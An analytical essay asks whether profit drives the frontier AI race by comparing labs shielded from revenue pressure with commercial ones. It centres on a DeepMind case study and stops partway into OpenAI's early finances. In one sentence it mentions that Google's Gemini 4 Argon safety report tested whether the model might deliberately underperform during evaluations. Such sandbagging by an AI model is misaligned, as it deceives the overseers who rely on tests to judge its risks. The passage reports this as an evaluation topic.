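# AI labs without revenue pressure as a test of whether profit drives the AI race

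## What the profit explanation claims and how these labs can test it

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. In late 2026 the standard examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such labs need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and machine time used to train and run models. Most pay for it by selling access to what they build, or by persuading investors that they soon will. The profit explanation of the AI race, held by many critics and a fair number of the labs' own staff, is that this need for money explains why the labs move so fast and why their safety work falls short.

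Some AI labs have not always had to sell products to fund their work, which allows a rough test of whether profit drives the AI race. Google paid DeepMind's bills for years, donors paid OpenAI's at the start, and a trading fund paid DeepSeek's. In those periods the labs were under little or no revenue pressure, which is the need to sell products soon to pay for the lab's work. We call a lab insulated while its budget does not depend on selling products, and commercial when it depends on sales or on investors who expect sales soon. If profit drives the race, we would expect insulated labs to be slower and more careful. How strongly we should expect this depends on which claim about profit is being tested, and people who blame profit make at least three.

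### What outsiders can measure

Racing means going faster than a lab would choose to go if it had no rivals, in order to be first or not to fall behind. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without Google, so outsiders have to infer racing from indirect evidence, mainly the time between releases and the growth in compute. Cutting corners means skipping or cutting back on safety tests, disclosure, legal duties or other precautions to save time or money. Outsiders can look for it in the time a lab spends on safety tests, missing safety documents and broken commitments.

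Release dates are public, so the gap between releases is the easiest evidence to collect. It is probably also the least informative, since a lab that ships a small update every month may be under less strain than one that ships a big model once a year. A release date chosen because of a competitor would be much better evidence. Fox Business, in *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, reported an allegation that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a rival's release. If that holds up in court, it is likely about the strongest public evidence we can get of racing in the strict sense.

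Growth in compute is a better guide to ambition, but it depends on how much money a lab has. An insulated lab on a fixed budget can grow slowly without exercising any restraint. Growth in compute also leaves out improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models, includes an example in which a lab triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. A lab with few chips and clever engineers could therefore be racing hard even if its compute figures are modest.

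Time spent on safety tests seems to be a useful but imperfect measure of a lab's care. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days with its later model o3. People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Some of the reduction may reflect greater efficiency, because OpenAI described, in an update to its safety framework, evaluations that it can run at scale and checks that they measure the right things.

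The time labs spend on safety is also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety work at three stages: containment in a sealed environment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse once outsiders have it. Counting only the weeks between a finished model and its launch misses the work done before and after. Longer gaps between tests can also be mistaken for a cut in testing. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

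Documents are simpler to check, because a lab either has a safety framework or doesn't. A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does if a model proves dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for extra precautions) in the frameworks of nine companies, including xAI and Google DeepMind. METR also noted how much the contents vary, so having a framework is a low bar.

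Some of these precautions are now legal duties, and a proven breach would be a clear case of corner-cutting. The accusations so far are contested. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers one of them, which OpenAI rejects.

Broken commitments should be the clearest measure, because the lab itself wrote the standard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts the best-known case. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the pledge to pause was gone. Anthropic still removed a precaution, although "broken" may be too strong a word because it made the change openly and kept a public changelog.

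Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by outside experts, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Weakened or broken pledges are a flawed measure, though, because a lab that never made any pledges has a perfect record.

### The profit explanation in its holders' words

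The most cited statement comes from inside the industry. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to change this. Thirteen current and former lab employees signed the letter, six of them anonymously. Eleven were from OpenAI, where they had worked under one such structure, a nonprofit board. The other two were from Google DeepMind.

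The claim is narrower than the arguments people use it to support. The signers wrote about secrecy, weak duties to share information, and contracts that stop staff from speaking. They did not write that the need to make sales shortens safety testing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, comes closer to that in its stated reason for grading companies: "Competitive pressures may reward profits over safety". Its remedy is to make safety practices comparable, so that a bad reputation hurts a company. The important word is probably "competitive". On this account, the problem is the contest between companies, and any one company's desire for money hardly matters.

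Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fox Business reported that he told the board in an email that the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else". In his account, AI capabilities, research and scaling came second, and alignment and safety third. Even without product and revenue on that list, safety would not come first. The email is good evidence that revenue mattered at OpenAI, but it also hints that something other than revenue was already ahead of safety.

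Florida's attorney general took up the theme in a *Complaint* (2026) filed on 1 June against OpenAI's companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, in The Next Web, quotes the complaint's description of an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". The phrase combines two motives, but a person can want to win an arms race without wanting a fortune. A lab with a rich patron is a good place to look for the first motive without the second.

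Journalists tend to state the idea more loosely. Tech Brew (2026), covering a run of departures from AI companies in February, described employees caught between user safety, technical progress and "their employers' need for more revenue". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, by September, important staff members still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. The view that the labs are racing is no longer fringe inside them, but there is disagreement over the cause.

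### Three versions of the claim

The own-revenue version is the claim that a lab races because it must itself sell products. Salaries and compute bills fall due every month, but a model earns nothing while it is being tested, so longer testing delays income. If this is right, labs insulated from revenue pressure should test for longer, release less often and keep more of their promises than commercial labs of similar ability at the same date. A lab that starts to depend on sales should begin to test for less time, release more often and keep fewer of its promises.

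Revenue pressure may also make a lab safer. Customers pay for models that are reliable and follow instructions, so a lab with customers has a commercial reason to do some kinds of safety work. An insulated lab lacks that reason. The reason is weaker when being first is very valuable, and it hardly covers dangers to people who aren't customers, such as those from models that help make weapons. Still, the own-revenue version of the profit explanation holds only if the harm from hurry outweighs the benefit from customers, and that needs evidence.

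According to the investor version of the profit explanation, a lab races because its owners expect a large return, even if it sells nothing yet. Frontier training runs cost more than most donors can give, so labs turn to large technology companies and investment funds. Managers know that a backer who suspects they might withhold a finished model for safety reasons can invest in a less scrupulous lab instead. On this version, a lab faces profit pressure if its funders want their money back with a profit.

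Insulated labs should then fall into two groups. Safe Superintelligence, which has investors and no product, should behave much like a commercial lab. LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to work away from commercial pressures, should behave differently. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $30 million from philanthropic donors. If a lab changes its funding, its conduct should change when it takes money from investors who seek a return, which may be years before its first sale. Labs owned by a parent company are harder to classify, because the parent may wait a decade for returns and then demand them all at once.

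In the market-wide version of the profit explanation, competition for profit sets a pace that every lab must follow, including labs that sell nothing. Those labs have to keep up because researchers want to work where the newest models are, governments consult the leading labs, and results that someone else has already published attract little interest. Bengio described part of this mechanism to Fortune (2026), saying that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI, and that competitive pressure pushes them on.

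If the market-wide version is right, insulated and commercial labs should look alike at any given date but change over time, all speeding up together when the market heats up, as it did after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People who feel trapped by competitors would also be likely to ask for a joint limit, as Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they want labs to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. That fits the market-wide version, though a company near the front of a race also has selfish reasons to favor an agreed speed limit.

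The market-wide version has a serious weakness because, at any single date, it makes the same prediction as the view that profit plays no part and labs race out of rivalry, fear or belief. Both predict no difference between the two kinds of lab. Only history can distinguish these explanations. If insulated labs were already racing each other when there was almost nothing to sell, that would count against the market-wide version as well as the other two.

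### Two ways to make the comparison

One design compares insulated labs with commercial labs at the same date, when they all face the same state of the technology, the same public mood and roughly the same rivals. Its weakness is that the labs differ in many ways besides their funding, and only about half a dozen insulated labs are worth comparing, which is too few to control for those differences statistically.

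The other design follows one lab before and after its funding changed. Much of the lab's culture stays the same, since many of the same people work in the same offices with the same idea of what they are doing. If testing gets shorter soon after the lab begins to need sales, the change in funding is a plausible cause. This design is the better of the two for testing the role of profit, but it has its own problems.

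It can be hard to date the change. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and completed a larger restructuring in 2025. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI's enterprises have functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, even though the nonprofit formally held a controlling interest. A release from 2022 came after the change if an analyst uses the 2019 date, but before it if they use 2023 or 2025.

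A decision to race may also cause a lab to change its funding. A lab seldom gives up comfortable funding for no reason. If its leaders decide to go faster and then seek investors because speed is expensive, the records will show new money followed by faster releases, although the decision to race came before both. Minutes and emails from before the funding change are better evidence of this order than any release calendar.

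Between 2019 and 2025, models became far more capable and the whole industry sped up, so any lab's conduct would probably have changed regardless of how it was funded. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the change at a lab whose funding stayed the same. If testing time fell by eight weeks at the lab with new funding and by three weeks at the other lab over the same years, the estimated effect of the new funding is a five-week reduction. This works only if the second lab was responding to industry-wide changes and not to the first lab.

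### Confounders

A confounder is another difference between two labs that could explain a difference in their conduct. Several of them matter here.

A comparison of labs needs to account first for how capable their models are, because safety frameworks usually demand the most from the most capable models. A lab well behind the frontier can skip the hardest tests without much danger, so its thin testing record may reflect weak models rather than carelessness. A lab just behind the leader may hurry more than the leader does, whatever its funding.

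Differences in funding also overlap with differences in country and law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to cover models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and it also maintains a voluntary framework that does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Some of what a lab appears to do out of conscience may therefore be legal compliance. But location cannot be the whole explanation, because the three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index included one each from the United States, China and Europe.

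An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The lab cannot recall it or monitor how people use it on their own machines. The lab therefore has to find problems before release, while a closed lab can keep monitoring for them for months afterwards. If both labs tested for six weeks before release, that would not mean they had taken equal care.

Founders' beliefs are the hardest confounder to remove, because funding isn't assigned at random. People who fear AI look for donors who share the fear, and people who think it will make them rich look for investors. A donor-funded lab may therefore be cautious because of its founders rather than its funding. Founders' beliefs could also lead a charity to race as hard as any company, if they held the view Bengio attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic that one must be at the frontier to do good.

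Differences in how much labs disclose distort the measurements. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers relied on public material and a voluntary company survey, so a secretive lab looks worse than it is, or at least worse than anyone can show it to be. Insulated labs may suffer more from this because they have no customers to reassure and less reason to publish. As noted, though, secrecy makes a lab look better on the measure of broken promises.

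Survivorship bias also distorts the comparison. A lab that declines to race may fall behind the frontier and no longer be counted, so the labs without revenue pressure that remain are disproportionately the ones that kept up.

### Spillover: an invented example

Spillover is an effect of commercial labs on insulated ones that hides the difference a comparison is meant to detect. Suppose two labs build similar models, and each would test a new model for 12 weeks if left to itself. Lab A sells its models, and its investors want income this quarter, so it cuts testing to 6 weeks. Lab B has all the money it needs and sells nothing. But when B publishes six weeks after A, nobody cites its result, and the best applicants go to A. So B also cuts its testing to 6 weeks.

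Sales pressure caused the whole cut at both labs, 6 weeks at A directly and 6 weeks at B indirectly, through its effect on A. Because the cuts are equal, an analyst who compares the two labs would find no difference and would probably conclude, wrongly, that sales pressure has no effect.

To allow for partial spillover, suppose B copies a share *s* of A's cut. B then tests for 12 − 6*s* weeks, and the measured difference is 6(1 − *s*) weeks. With no copying, the difference is 6 weeks, the true effect of sales pressure on A. It falls to 3 weeks if B copies half the cut and to 0 if B copies all of it. The measured difference therefore understates the effect whenever B follows A. If B instead tests for longer to distinguish itself from A, *s* is negative and the difference overstates the effect.

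In the before-and-after design, adding a control can make the estimate worse. Suppose A was funded by donations until last year and began to sell this year. Its testing fell from 12 weeks to 6, so the simple comparison correctly gives an effect of 6 weeks. A more careful analyst would subtract the change at B, whose funding stayed the same, to remove changes that would have happened anyway. But B's testing also fell by 6 weeks, so the estimate is again zero even though the effect is real.

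A null result of this kind counts against the own-revenue version, which implies that B, with nothing to sell, should have kept its 12 weeks. It is consistent with the market-wide version, which implies no difference, and with the investor version if B's backers hope for a return one day. If B is funded by gifts, the investor version cannot explain B's cut either. A null result does not prove the market-wide version, because two labs racing purely for glory would also show no difference. The order of events helps to distinguish these two explanations. In the example, A cut first, for money, and B followed, which a record of who cut first and what was said at the time would show.

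Some real labs have written spillover into their rules. Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite of its policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have catastrophic risk under control. The commitment doesn't apply if a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then.

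OpenAI has a milder clause. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise. An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor was blunter, and saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

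These clauses are decent evidence that commercial labs expect to follow one another, but weaker evidence about insulated labs, none of which wrote them. It is also very convenient for a company to believe that its rivals left it no choice, and Anthropic conceded in the same policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Whether a lab with nothing to sell is forced to follow its rivals has to be judged case by case.

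### The cases

DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek each lost their insulation from revenue pressure at a roughly known date, so they allow a before-and-after comparison. Safe Superintelligence and LawZero can only be compared with other labs at the same date. LawZero, universities and public institutes have far smaller budgets than the frontier labs, which limits what their restraint can prove. The table gives the years in which sales did not have to cover each lab's costs. Those years are hard to define for xAI because it began selling early, while its founder and investors still covered most of its costs.

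| Lab | Source of money | Years |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google, its parent company | 2014–2023 |
| OpenAI | Donors | 2015–2019 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder, and outside investors | From 2023 |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese trading fund | 2023–2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors willing to wait for a product | From 2024 |
| LawZero | Philanthropic donors | From 2025 |
| Universities and public institutes | Grants and public compute | Varies by institution |

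## DeepMind, paid for by Google, from 2014 to 2023

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, when few serious researchers would admit to that aim. Google bought the company in 2014 and covered its costs for the next nine years, during which DeepMind sold almost nothing to the public. British law requires companies to file accounts, so the subsidy is unusually easy to follow.

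### The purchase and its conditions

Google paid about £400 million for DeepMind. The founders said afterwards that Google had also accepted their conditions that an ethics board would oversee the technology and that nobody would use it for military purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not check whether it did anything. *DeepMind and Google*, a long magazine article about the two companies, reports a further contract that would put the board in control of any AGI the lab produced.

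The founders evidently saw that a lab with no sales targets could still serve its owner's purposes. The reported conditions covered who would control the technology and what they could use it for, but none would have slowed the research.

### The subsidy in the accounts

At first, Google supported DeepMind with loans. According to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*, DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, when its staff costs nearly doubled to £400 million. It then owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

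BusinessLIVE's *Google's DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) reported that in 2019 a Google unit in Ireland waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, along with the interest. The waiver covered most of DeepMind's losses for 2017 to 2019, which add up to about £1.25 billion. An independent start-up with that record would have needed new investors or a product, but DeepMind got a promise of at least one more year of funding.

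| Year | Turnover (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | +61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | +113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | +174 |

DeepMind moved into profit in 2020, but its customers were other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, defines turnover as payment for research and development from other companies in the group. The definition is the same for 2023 and 2024. By that definition, all of DeepMind's turnover in those three years came from inside Alphabet.

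The payments also moved with DeepMind's costs. In 2022 its administration expenses fell by £244 million and its turnover fell by £284 million. In each year from 2021 to 2023, turnover exceeded those expenses by 7 to 10 percent. This is roughly what we would see if Google reimbursed the lab's costs and added a margin, which is a common way for multinationals to price work between subsidiaries. The profits are therefore poor evidence that DeepMind's research made Google enough money to cover its cost.

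DeepMind had a team that adapted some of its research for Google's products, and its methods improved Google's synthetic voices and the cooling of its data centers. So DeepMind had some reason to be useful to its owner, but this pressure was much weaker than needing outside customers to meet payroll.

DeepMind's protection from revenue pressure was also less secure than nine years of support suggests. In the accounts for 2022, Google LLC gave a written assurance of support for at least twelve months, and the accounts for each of the next two years contain a similar one. Auditors routinely ask for such letters, so they aren't evidence of a threat to withdraw funding, but DeepMind had no endowment to fall back on if its owner did so.

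### Pace and openness

DeepMind spent Google's money on research that a lab that needed sales would probably have avoided. It specialized in deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. As TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) explained, this work is very expensive and has few commercial uses, partly because a model often has to be trained in the environment where it will operate. The results included AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the methods behind both in *Nature*.

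DeepMind was more reserved with language models. In December 2021 it described Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in a long paper that examined the model's biases and toxic outputs, and it released a separate study of the risks of such systems. It did not offer Gopher to the public. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, it described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained to follow rules and cite evidence, but did not release it to the public either.

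This restraint fits the own-revenue version of the profit explanation, which holds that a lab with nothing to sell has no reason to rush out a product. But the rest of Google, one of the most commercial companies in the world, showed similar restraint. It announced its own chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 and kept it from general use. Before ChatGPT, a big company risked serious damage to its reputation if its chatbot said something awful, and no rival was forcing it to take that risk.

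The founders said little in public about a race. Hassabis liked to compare DeepMind to the Apollo program, meaning a large, well-funded scientific effort, though Apollo was also part of a race with the Soviet Union. On DeepMind's podcast in early 2022, he suggested that as labs approached AGI it might be best to stop pushing performance and study the systems closely. In January 2023 he told *Time* that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things.

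Others thought a race was on. OpenAI's founders set up their lab in 2015 partly in response to Google's lead, and DeepMind was the lab they were trying to catch. A lab that is comfortably ahead may sound relaxed for that reason alone, so Hassabis's remarks are only modest evidence of how Google's funding affected DeepMind.

### The Royal Free case

DeepMind's best-known failure in these years involved hospital records. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, noted that the records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to warn doctors and nurses of acute kidney injury. Tom's Hardware's *Royal Free, DeepMind Patient Data Sharing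 Deal Violated UK's Data Protection Law* described the work as part of a five-year deal.

The Royal Free relied on implied consent as its legal basis for sharing the records. British clinicians can generally share a patient's records with others involved in that patient's direct care without asking each time, on the assumption that the patient would expect it. But DeepMind received the records to test whether Streams was safe, and most of the 1.6 million people had no kidney injury. Fiona Caldicott, then the government's adviser on patient data, concluded in early 2017 that testing an app was not direct care, so implied consent was the wrong basis.

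The Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. The main complaint was that the hospital had not adequately told patients how it would use their data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017), a law firm, counted failures under at least four of the Act's principles. SecurityWeek quoted the Commissioner's finding that the records had not been pseudonymised (names and other identifiers replaced with codes), so they still identified patients when DeepMind received them.

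The Commissioner could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000 but instead asked it to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) argued that a fine would have been hard to justify, because the law allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress. An audit the hospital commissioned found in 2018 that its use of Streams at that time was lawful.

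The Commissioner made no demands of DeepMind. The Royal Free was the data controller, the body legally responsible for deciding how to use the records, and DeepMind processed them on its behalf. This case therefore adds nothing to a count limited to formal breaches by the lab itself.

DeepMind accepted blame in a statement on the day of the ruling. It attributed its mistakes to its "determination to achieve quick impact" and admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the NHS and the rules on patient data were. It also said it had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about patients and the public, and wrote, "We got that wrong." It promised to do better, and had already signed a new contract with the hospital and appointed a panel of outside reviewers.

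DeepMind hurried past a legal precaution even though Google was paying its bills. Sales can hardly explain this, since DeepMind did not need the Royal Free's money to fund its work. It may have hoped to build a health business one day, so the investor version of the profit explanation is still possible. I would not call it racing, because no rival was close to shipping a similar app. Enthusiasm and inexperience seem enough to explain the haste.

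DeepMind had assured the public that it operated separately from Google and that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts or products. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind told its critics that the hospitals still controlled the data, which may well have been true, but the separation it had offered as reassurance depended on its owner's willingness to maintain it.

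### The attempt to leave Google's control

By then the founders had been trying for years to make the separation a legal one. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report on the negotiations, in which DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out from Google and, among other options, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They had in mind a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can expect dividends.

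According to the *Journal*'s sources, they argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. They still wanted Google's money, which was a lot to ask of a company that, according to a Verge article reposted by TechYes, was covering large losses and was keen to earn something from the lab's researchers.

Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind stayed a wholly owned subsidiary. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work. A board with an outside majority would at least have given people without a stake in Google's profits the power to object.

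The failed talks are good evidence that DeepMind was still subject to its owner's interests even without revenue pressure. They are also relevant to the worry that a lab may decide to race first and change its funding afterwards, because DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for less commercial control and did not get it. When the lab moved closer to Google's products two years later, it was probably not because its founders had wanted that all along.

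### ChatGPT and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. On 20 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis.

Sifted, a publication on European start-ups, described DeepMind as largely independent until its merger with Google Brain, with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to do speculative research. It wrote that Google had now "realised the race is on" and had merged the two labs to win it. The merged lab's main job was to build Gemini, a family of models for use across Google's products.

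The company's filings show the change. For 2022, the directors described DeepMind's mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which cover 2023, the mission was to build AI responsibly and "improve billions of people's lives". The company's business changed from research and the application of machine learning to "AI systems development". The directors wrote that the two labs had come together "to accelerate progress" in AI.

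They also wrote that the merger had no effect on the company's operations. This is probably right in the narrow legal sense, since DeepMind still did research for other parts of Alphabet, which still paid for it. Turnover rose to £1,527 million, and DeepMind paid a dividend of £175 million, its first in at least three years. The dividend is weak evidence of commercial success because the money had come from Alphabet. Google LLC also renewed its promise of support.

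This complicates the before-and-after comparison. I date the end of DeepMind's insulation from revenue pressure to 2023 because its models then became central to products that Google had to sell and defend. Google still funded the lab after that, but it wanted something different in return.

The lab did speed up. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, eight months after announcing the merger. By 2026 releases were frequent, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists seven documents published or updated between 26 August and 5 November of that year. Some of those are for small models or updates, so the count exaggerates the pace, but DeepMind in 2019 had no comparable series of products to document.

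DeepMind's tone also changed. When Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 to concentrate on science, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the lab "must operate with absolute intention and velocity", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). It is hard to imagine DeepMind's leaders choosing the word "velocity" in 2019, though Kavukcuoglu also said that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed.

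### Limits on publishing

Google became less open with its research at about the same time. Hassabis told *Time* in January 2023 that DeepMind might have to publish less, because some organizations were reading its research without contributing any of their own. The *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products.

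In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Some researchers said it had become very hard to publish anything that might help a competitor or embarrass Google. DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

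These limits are good evidence of competition but do not show that the lab became less careful. A lab worried about dangerous AI might also keep its methods to itself, and some safety researchers think labs should publish less about how to make models more capable. The reported reluctance to publish results that reflect badly on Google's own models is worrying, though, because outsiders need those results to judge the risks.

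### Safety reports for Gemini

The clearest dispute over a broken promise came in late March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's earlier promises, including one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't published one a week later.

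Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after it released the model. The card was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would follow once it made the final version of the model fully available. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states the general rule that each family of models will get one detailed report.

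The disagreement comes down to whether a "preview" counts as a release. Google had a point that the model was not final, but anyone could use it, and a dangerous ability would have been just as dangerous in a preview. If a lab can publish its safety findings whenever it decides a model is finished, the promise to publish them puts very little pressure on it. I think the critics were right about the purpose of the promise, even if Google can defend itself on the wording.

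Google's safety reporting improved afterwards. In November 2025 it published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, in which it admitted that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were highly uncertain. When it opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone on 13 October 2026, it published the model card the same day, along with Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on the company's approach to safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers misuse, tests by outside organizations, the risk of losing control of the model and whether the model might underperform on purpose during tests.

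In the same report, Google examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. It found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole.

DeepMind's disclosure therefore got worse and then better while its funding stayed much the same. The law may explain part of the improvement, because California began requiring safety disclosures from large AI developers in January 2026 and the European Union had introduced its own requirements. The systems' greater ability probably explains another part, because a Go program did not need a 90-page report on its dangers and Google had more to test for in 2026 than in 2022.

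### A rival or a need for revenue

An alternative to the profit explanation is that DeepMind changed because language models became far more capable and a serious competitor appeared. The timing fits, since Google already wanted to make money before ChatGPT and Alphabet was still funding DeepMind after it, but in the winter of 2022 DeepMind had a new rival whose product millions of people were using. If so, any proud lab would have sped up, including one run by a charity.

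My main doubt is that the effect of the rival is hard to separate from the effect of revenue. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which earns most of its money from advertising. Google might have cared much less about a brilliant chatbot that didn't threaten search. The investor version of the profit explanation fits this fairly well, because Google waited years for a return and then wanted it quickly once its main business was at risk. The own-revenue version fits badly, since DeepMind still didn't need to find customers.

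AlphaFold offers a better way to separate the effects of competition and profit, because DeepMind faced competition over two AlphaFold releases but had more commercial interest in the second. In June 2021 academics led by David Baker at the University of Washington described a rival system for predicting protein structures that was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Within days Hassabis said that DeepMind would share its system, and in July the lab published the full method and the code. Competition seems to have made DeepMind more open when little money was at stake.

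Later in 2021 Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses this research to discover drugs. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code and offered researchers a website with limits on its use. A DeepMind research leader told *Nature* that the lab had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial work. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code in November but restricted the trained parameters to academic use.

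This is only one pair of releases, and DeepMind had also consulted experts on whether AlphaFold 3 could help someone make a biological weapon, so caution may have played some part. Still, the lab's own explanation included commercial interests, and ChatGPT did not compete with AlphaFold in predicting protein structures. I think this is decent evidence that money made DeepMind less open, though we can learn little from it about whether money made the lab less safe.

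## OpenAI as a charity, and xAI as a founder's project

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Unlike DeepMind, which had a rich owner, OpenAI had no owner, so nobody held shares that would gain value if it succeeded. According to TribLive's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the tax authorities that its goal was to advance AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no product for sale until June 2020.

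When OpenAI was a charity, its founders often wrote with urgency about Google in private emails that are now public. This is evidence against the idea that profit is what makes labs race.

### Pledges and donations

OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but on 22 November 2015 Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

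The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that OpenAI received about $130 million in donations from 2016 to 2019, or 13 percent of the $1 billion pledged, and had no income from services in any year. Its spending fell sharply in 2019 because it moved its staff to a new company.

| Year | Donations ($m) | Income from services ($m) | Spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 0 | 11.2 |
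| 2017 | 33.2 | 0 | 28.7 |
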